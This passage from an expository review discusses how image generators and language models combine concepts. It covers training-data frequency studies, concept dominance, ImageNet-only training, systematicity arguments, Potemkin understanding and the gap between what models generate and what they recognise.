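$\mathrm{Pa}(z)$ stands for the features that directly determine $z$, and the support is the set of values they can take. So the values that determine a feature must already have occurred in training, but different features can rely on different training pictures. For example, the picture of the chicken shows a beak touching rice, and pictures of other peacocks show the tail.

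On this view, a combination can be new at one level and familiar at another. If a generator was trained on images of a cat in lipstick, the only new part of a fox in lipstick may be the fox's fur. If it was trained on images of lipstick only on people, how new the fox is depends on whether the generator represents a muzzle and human lips as versions of the same thing. Counting captions that mention both "fox" and "lipstick" would not show this.

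The theorem gives a sufficient condition, although Kong and colleagues describe it as "if and only if" in their discussion. It also describes what a model could do if it had found the right hidden features. Kong and colleagues prove that text and pictures can reveal those features, but the proof relies on assumptions that are hard to verify for photographs, such as smooth and invertible relations between the levels.

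### Counting combinations in a real training set

Counts of concepts in real training data initially suggested that models might be weak at recombining them. Udandarao and colleagues argued in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) that CLIP and similar models need exponentially more examples of a concept to keep improving at the same rate. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds ten points to a model's score, the next ten points might take 10,000 pictures in total. This seems to imply that models will struggle with unusual scenes, because combinations of concepts are much rarer than the concepts themselves.

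The rarity of a combination in the training data would matter less if a model could work out the combination from common parts. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using CLIP models trained on public collections of between 3 million and 400 million pictures. The models had to find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture. Using 945 nouns for ordinary objects, the researchers selected test examples whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data, but never all together. Between 17 and 44 percent of the captions met this condition, depending on the training set.

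CLIP found pictures for the unseen combinations about as well as for the familiar ones. Its success also rose steadily with the average frequency of the objects, which the researchers calculated as a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\big)^{1/n}$$

An object that appears 10,000 times and one that appears 100 times have a geometric mean of 1,000, well below their ordinary average of 5,050. The rarer object therefore limits the pair. For data of this kind, the exponential requirement seems to apply to the individual objects, and combining them requires little extra data.

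The result is encouraging but limited. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a simple search engine could find a picture of two objects by looking for one and then filtering for the other, without working out how they relate, and CLIP is known to be largely insensitive to word order. Their test also involves recognizing images rather than generating them. Some of the combinations may not have been new, because the study counted an object as present in a training example only if software found it in the picture and the caption also named it. A photograph of a dog on a sofa captioned "my dog" would not count as a dog with a sofa.

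### When one concept pushes out another

Generators have done worse than CLIP on some pairs of ordinary objects. In 2023, Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL all failed to draw "a tea cup of iced coke" and instead drew the drink in a glass, which the prompt never mentioned. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate more such pairs, including food in the wrong city and animals in the wrong habitat. They made 20 pictures of each of 499 pairs. For 272 pairs, none of the 20 was right, and they attributed 173 of those failures to an unmentioned third object like the glass. The tea cup was still difficult in a July 2024 retest, though DALL-E 3 did somewhat better when GPT-4 elaborated the prompt.

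Their remedy is better evidence about the cause than the failures are. They gave Stable Diffusion XL only "tea cup" for the early denoising steps and the complete prompt for the rest. More than half of the 173 pairs then produced at least one correct picture in 20. As with the small blue circle, the model could draw something it hadn't drawn from the plain request. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to training pictures in which iced coke usually comes in a glass. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they changed the sampling and not the data.

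Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, changed the training data. Given their main example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", two versions of Stable Diffusion drew the castle but usually no coaster. Pictures of the castle look much alike, while coasters come in many shapes and patterns. Jeong and Lee suspected that a concept with very uniform training pictures suppresses the other concept in the prompt.

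They scored each picture with a vision-language model that answered five yes-or-no questions about each concept. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the dominant concept and its partner, the score is

$$\text{dominance} = 100 \times \frac{C_1\,(5 - C_2)}{25}$$

A picture of a perfect castle with no trace of a coaster scores 100, and one that fully shows both scores 0. In the experiment, Stable Diffusion learned new concepts such as "sks castle", where "sks" is a meaningless word, from sets of 120 pictures that ranged from nearly identical views of one landmark to more varied ones. Each new concept was then paired with other objects in 100 prompts. The more uniform the training pictures, the more the new concept tended to dominate, whichever concept the prompt named first.

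Because the researchers chose the training pictures, this is good evidence of cause and effect for concepts added to a finished model. It is less certain that the castle's dominance arose in the same way during the original training, which also included a very large number of other pictures.

The failures that Jeong and Lee collected are also evidence against novelty as the explanation. They took their 300 test prompts from captions in LAION, the public collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained, so the model may well have been trained on a picture of a Neuschwanstein coaster. A prompt can therefore fail even when the combination it describes was in the training data. All 300 are prompts that an early version of Stable Diffusion got wrong, but 85 percent of them still scored above the threshold for dominance on the newer Stable Diffusion XL.

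If frequency alone mattered, the rarer concept in a pair should be the weak one, but uniformity could let a rare landmark push out a common household object. In *RADIANCE*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) give newer examples of lopsided pairs, such as "a thorny dolphin" that loses its thorns or stops looking like a dolphin. They attribute this to how rare the pair is in training, but their work is mainly a method for correcting the pictures and doesn't separate rarity from uniformity.

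### Training on ImageNet alone

Another approach is to train only on a collection of pictures that anyone can inspect. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained generators on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million pictures, mostly of single objects, sorted into about a thousand categories. One model trained with captions such as "an image of golden retriever" scored 0.11 on GenEval. The same design scored 0.55 when trained on the same pictures with long captions written by software.

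They then pasted smaller pictures from one category onto pictures from another and captioned the results. In the design that gained most, this raised the score for two objects from 0.56 to 0.69, and for two objects in different colours from 0.24 to 0.40. The pasted pictures didn't help a design that works directly on pixels. Making the model larger didn't help either. These results fit the experiments with shapes, in which complete labels and a variety of combinations mattered more than the number of pictures.

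When asked for a hybrid animal, the final model also put a giraffe's head and neck on a tortoise. This suggests that a model can learn to combine concepts without training on billions of pictures. But only the image generator was limited to ImageNet. The language model that encodes the prompts and the software that wrote the captions had learned from much larger collections, and a language model also expanded the test prompts in the comparisons of training methods. Degeorge and colleagues didn't remove specific combinations from ImageNet, so the study shows how little image data the generator needs but doesn't show which combinations were new to it.

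### From small models to large ones

Successes in small models carry over to larger ones better than failures do. If a diffusion model can draw a small blue triangle after training on 6,000 pictures that contain none, that one case refutes the claim that such networks can only copy or blend, and no finding about a larger model of the same kind would change that.

A failure in a small model may just reflect its narrow training. MaskGIT's trouble with triangles doesn't show that a commercial system built on discrete codes and trained on millions of varied scenes would share it. The exact thresholds are also unlikely to transfer. One shape had to appear in six of eight colours, but that is little help in estimating how many images of animals in make-up a generator needs in training.

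The direction of an effect is a safer guess, particularly where larger models show it too. Longer captions helped both DALL-E 3 and the ImageNet models. Farid and colleagues compared two video models trained on driving scenes that included no turns at night. The continuous model produced turns at night two to three times as often as the discrete one, though neither did so reliably. Sethi and colleagues ran their tests of single properties on eight ready-made text-to-image models. None followed a requested size, and the best got 58 percent of counts right. However, a ready-made model has to get the size from the prompt's wording, so it may have misinterpreted the words rather than been unable to draw the size.

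Coverage is much harder to achieve with a realistic vocabulary. The 945 nouns in the CLIP study allow about 446,000 pairs and 140 million triples, even without colours or poses. No collection will contain three quarters of those, as the best small grids did. Large generators must work with much thinner coverage, presumably because many combinations share parts, as a peacock and a chicken both have beaks. Existing counts for generators don't test this. For example, the correlation of 0.85 that Teotia and colleagues found between training pictures and default output concerns one attribute of one object at a time.

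The small experiments also leave out most of what made the scenes in the 2022 bet difficult. Their pictures contain one object or several unrelated ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often relational, but their shapes never hold, wear or ride anything. An experiment on roles could use the same method, with training pictures in which circles carry triangles and squares carry circles, but triangles never carry anything.

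## What the failures can show about a grasp of concepts

When a generator puts the lipstick on the astronaut, whether it lacks a concept depends partly on what having a concept involves. Philosophers and psychologists haven't settled on a definition, but they look for several abilities that normally go together in people. Someone who has the concept of riding can sort cases, such as telling a rider from a person leading a horse. They can draw inferences, such as that the horse bears the rider's weight. They can combine riding with other concepts, including ones they have never seen it paired with. They also apply it the same way whether they are describing a scene, drawing it or judging someone else's drawing. A generative model may have some of these abilities without the others, which is one reason people draw different conclusions from the same failures.

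### Combining concepts freely

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) gave the best-known argument about free combination in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They held that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation was that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules, much as speakers build sentences from words. A neural network need not contain such parts, so in their view nothing guarantees that a network capable of one thought is capable of the other.

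*Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematic thought fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematic thought by implementing a "language of thought", it isn't an alternative to the theory it was meant to replace. So a generator that drew every scene correctly wouldn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because training might have given it something like the parts and rules they describe.

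For pictures, systematicity suggests a simple test. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words, so a generator that ignored word order would draw from the same distribution for both. If each picture shows one horse and one astronaut, it can satisfy at most one of the two prompts. For such a generator, then,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{astronaut rides horse}) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{horse rides astronaut}) \le 1$$

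A sum clearly above 1 would prove that the generator uses word order, but a perfect score on the familiar scene alone would not. A generator that doesn't use word order might also succeed with the familiar scene and fail with the reverse, as Imagen did. The test only covers who does what to whom, so a generator could pass it without connecting riding to weight or movement.

### How people fill gaps

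Some behaviour that looks like a weakness in machines is also common in people. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens, participants waited briefly in an office and later tried to recall what was in it. Some remembered books, although the office had none. They had filled the gap with what offices usually contain, much as a generator fills in the colour of a dog when the prompt doesn't specify it.

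People's sense of what is typical doesn't combine in a simple way either. Also in 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith criticised a rule from fuzzy logic in which a thing is only as typical of a combined concept as it is of the part it fits less well:

$$t_{\text{pet fish}}(x) = \min\{t_{\text{pet}}(x),\; t_{\text{fish}}(x)\}$$

A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. If it scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish (invented numbers), the rule gives it the lower score, 0.3, as a pet fish, but most people would rate it near the top.

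Multiplying the scores and rescaling them would rank the guppy first, since dogs aren't fish and few people keep salmon. But no such formula predicts that the fish lives in a bowl, which is typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general. People know about the bowl because they have seen pet fish, or because they can work out that a fish indoors needs water. Jerry Fodor later used the example to argue that concepts can't be prototypes (summaries of typical cases), because prototypes, unlike concepts, don't combine.

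If Fodor was right, default output reveals little about a model's grasp of concepts, because a picture from a bare prompt shows at best a prototype. A system could draw a typical fish without knowing what a pet fish is. It is also easy to hold a machine to a standard that people don't meet. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how human bias can affect the interpretation of such comparisons.

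### Four explanations of a wrong picture

Vitor took the failures as a sign that the models had no internal model of the world, and Marcus has made a similar case. They argue that someone who understands riding knows who carries whom, so the reversed scene should be about as easy to imagine as the usual one. A system that manages only the usual scene may have stored that scene rather than the relation. The errors fit this explanation, since they restore the usual arrangement by putting the lipstick on the human and the rider on the horse.

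But Imagen's success with the reworded prompt suggested that a strong habit can produce the same errors in a system that represents the relation only weakly. Later generators also drew scenes that had seemed to require a world model. Critics can reasonably move on to harder scenes, but their argument would be stronger if they said in advance which scenes need a world model and why. A world model may also not be the right standard. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses case studies to argue that a system could have one and still fall short of human-level understanding.

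Alexander rejects the contrast between matching patterns and understanding, and thinks the difference between people and models is one of depth. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give this view some support in *Understanding Large Language Models*, where they argue that critics are wrong to infer from a simple training objective, such as predicting the next word, that a model can only memorize patterns. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants that people are still much better at "a certain form of mental agency", though he calls this a large difference in degree. He also worries that models might keep improving without ever being able to complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt, as a smart person can.

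It is hard to say what makes a pattern deep. If success is the only sign of depth, the view can't predict which scenes a model will get wrong. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a vast table. It could pass any conversational test of limited length, yet few people would say it understood anything. Depth therefore needs a separate measure, such as how far a model can move from the combinations in its training data. In a modest example, a diffusion model drew small blue circles after training only on other combinations of size and colour. It could not have found these circles in a table of its training pictures.

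Others argue that the model has the ability but the prompt fails to elicit it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence from performance, because a machine may fail for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Park and colleagues compare such a model to a bilingual person who mostly speaks one language and shows knowledge of the other only when given a reason to use it. They also point to BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks on which language models did poorly until researchers asked them to reason step by step.

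This explanation can excuse too much, since one can blame almost any failure on the prompt. It becomes convincing when somebody finds a prompt that works and shows that it doesn't simply contain the answer, though that can be hard to judge. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether models can track what other people believe. In the usual version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside, and so expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the prompt stated what a transparent bag implies.

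They concluded that many of the errors came from a poor model of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. So a model can fail a test that seems to be about one concept because of a poor grasp of another. But expecting people to see into a transparent bag is part of knowing what "transparent" means, and Vitor could fairly count the failure to expect this as a gap in the model's grasp of the world. The hint helped because it supplied an inference that the model should have made.

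The user may also have left something out. That is clearly the problem when an agent has to choose between the two reservations for Sophia Silva. It is a weaker excuse for the cherry tree that blossomed in winter, because anyone who knows what winter does to cherry trees can infer that the branches should be bare. An omission therefore excuses the model only when the missing detail doesn't follow from the concepts in the prompt. It doesn't excuse the failure with the horse and the astronaut, because that prompt states both roles.

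### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are consistent across different uses of a concept. They start from the fact that a short exam can show whether a person understands something, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

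To make this precise, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept mark every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f = f^*$$

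A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must then have the right interpretation. A language model might have an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, so it could answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name.

In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by sorting examples, writing new ones under constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that they didn't.

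In a separate test, nine models each produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether their own output fitted the concept. The table gives error rates for four of them.

| Model | Wrong when sorting | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
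| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The published figures for sorting and self-disagreement are twice the raw rates, because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The objection is fair for readers who take 0.55 to mean that 55 percent of answers were wrong. But the critique also halves the figures for writing and editing, which according to the paper were never doubled, so the failure rate at writing examples is in fact 40 percent.

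The critique's main objection is that the paper has no human baseline. Students often memorize a definition for an exam and can't apply it, so the claim that no human would show this pattern is too strong. The critic guesses that people would still do better than the models, which seems likely, but nobody measured it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but examples can't establish how often such mistakes occur.

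They also tried a stricter keystone that required correct sorting as well as a correct definition, and found only modest gains. But they measured success by whether a model then answered ten more questions correctly, which even a fairly accurate model would often fail to do.

Some of the errors may have narrower causes. Rhyme depends on sound, and a language model works on written tokens, so GPT-4o could know the rule and still be bad at finding words that satisfy it. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 responses on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and even experts might disagree about some of them.

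The self-disagreement results are the most informative about the models' grasp of concepts, and they differ greatly between models. GPT-4o rejected its own examples about a third of the time, which suggests that it lacked a single, stable idea of the concept. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with itself but still often misapplied the concepts, so conflicting ideas of the same concept do not explain its errors.

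Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write and answer new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then grade the answers. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. Across all models, 31 percent of the grades were wrong. Some of the answers contained deliberate errors, to catch models that approve everything. If half did, a model that approved everything would be wrong 50 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3 were close to that rate, at 43 and 41 percent, so their errors may reflect lenient marking more than confusion about the concepts.

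### Consistency without correctness

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, makes consistency look less useful as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Some of the twelve tests repeat the earlier method of having a model produce an example and then judge it. In another, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is the right answer, then tries to solve it. Models sometimes answered the original question, rewrote it properly and then failed to choose "none of the above".

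On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the ten models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. The mean of these is 0.78, the same as the average in the 2025 test. The concepts and most of the models differ, so the matching averages don't rule out improvement. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in 2025, was close to perfect on several tests of this kind in 2026. A score that changes so much for one model probably depends heavily on the choice of concepts and the wording of the prompts.

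A model can apply the same wrong idea every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for general medical knowledge. The comparison involves at most ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The link may be partly due to some models' tendency to approve whatever they are shown, which would make them look consistent and also let errors through.

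### Creating something and recognizing it

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues proposed that generative models could create things they didn't understand. Their hypothesis compares models with people. If a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the person should be clearly better at understanding them:

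$$g(\text{human}) = g(\text{model}) \;\Longrightarrow\; u(\text{human}) - u(\text{model}) > \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is performance at generating, $u$ is performance at understanding, and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. In the tests of understanding, models had to pick the right answer from several candidates or answer questions about text they had just written.

On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking out correct ones. GPT-4 matched news articles with their summaries every time when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. It also wrote a story in which friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

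The evidence from pictures was weaker. Midjourney drew the pictures, and separate systems such as CLIP had to recognize them, so a failure showed only that one company's generator was more impressive than another's recognition system. West and colleagues also assumed, but did not test, that people could answer questions about their own work almost perfectly.

In later tests, models have mostly been better at recognizing than at creating. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. One asks for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, by name or as a portrait. Another shows three ducks and two birds and asks for the numbers the other way round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which produces both text and pictures, got these results:

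| Kind of question | Correct in words | Correct as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 94.6% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| Swapping two numbers | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Editing instructions | 73.4% | 77.7% |

This counts against the popular version of the 2023 hypothesis, that models create more than they can understand. It doesn't directly contradict the hypothesis itself, which compared models with people. A portrait also needs more correct details than a name, so part of the gap comes from the form of the answer.

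When Wang and colleagues taught several open models a new fact through text alone or pictures alone, the models' output in the other medium often changed little. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) reports a similar gap and finds that reasoning in words before drawing helped reduce it. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes the gap partly to the narrow connection between the language model and the image generator in many such systems. One part of a system may therefore have a concept that another part lacks.

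For facts, the order in which models learn explains some of the gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. After being retrained with a different answer, they gave the new one but still accepted the old one. These responses are not necessarily contradictory, because the new training sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, and a disease can have two cures.

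Some disagreement between what a model writes and what it accepts is also harmless. A model that nearly always compares time to a river may rightly accept a comparison to a thief, even if it would hardly ever write one. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) corrects for how common each answer is before comparing a model's writing with its judgments, and describes training that brings the two closer together.

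### From a pattern of results to an inference

A single failed prompt is compatible with all four explanations. Researchers can narrow them down by changing the prompt, then the model's internal state, and checking which changes make the missing feature appear.

| Result | Example | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent by default, present on request | Red refrigerators in DIMCIM | The default is a habit, and the model can draw the feature | The model learned that exact combination from training pictures |
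| Absent on request, present after rewriting | 23 dice that add up to 131 | The generator can draw the scene but didn't get there from the original words | The rewriter solved the problem, or the new prompt sets an easier task |
| Reachable only by changing the model's internal state | Women in hats, for a model trained on none | The model has the parts it needs, and the prompt doesn't activate them | The intervention supplied what was missing |
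| Absent under every method tried | A small blue circle early in training | The model lacks the ability | The methods were poor, the samples too few or the scoring wrong |

Producing a red refrigerator on request is weak evidence that a model can combine concepts, because many photographs show red refrigerators. The evidence would be stronger if the combination were absent from the training data and the model could also recognize it, describe it and draw the right inferences about it. Even then, the model could be reaching the answer differently from a person. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably, and treats this as separate from whether the system has a humanlike mind. A user who wants a picture of a fox in lipstick may only need to know whether the model can reliably produce one.

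Success with a rewritten prompt is the best evidence about the image generator when the rewrite adds only what the original prompt already implied. In the dice example, the rewriter also did the arithmetic. If the user is judging the whole system, though, it doesn't matter which part solved the problem. A useful control would be a rewritten prompt of the same length and style that leaves out the solution.

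The same worry applies more strongly to internal interventions, because a strong enough intervention may create the picture itself rather than reveal what the model can do. This is probably not what happened with the small blue circle, since the same interventions failed earlier in training. Even so, a capability that no ordinary prompt can reach may interest only researchers.

Complete failure is the strongest evidence that something is missing, but it takes many attempts to establish. If a generator gets none of 20 independent pictures right, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. The attempts also need to vary, because a generator that fails with short prompts might succeed with a longer description, a sketch or a step of reasoning first. Published failures can also be out of date by the time anyone reads them. *Frontier Lag* (2026),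 an audit of academic evaluations of AI, found that they often concern models well behind the best available and leave out details of how the researchers set them up. For example, all seven models in the main experiment on Potemkin understanding date from 2025 or earlier.
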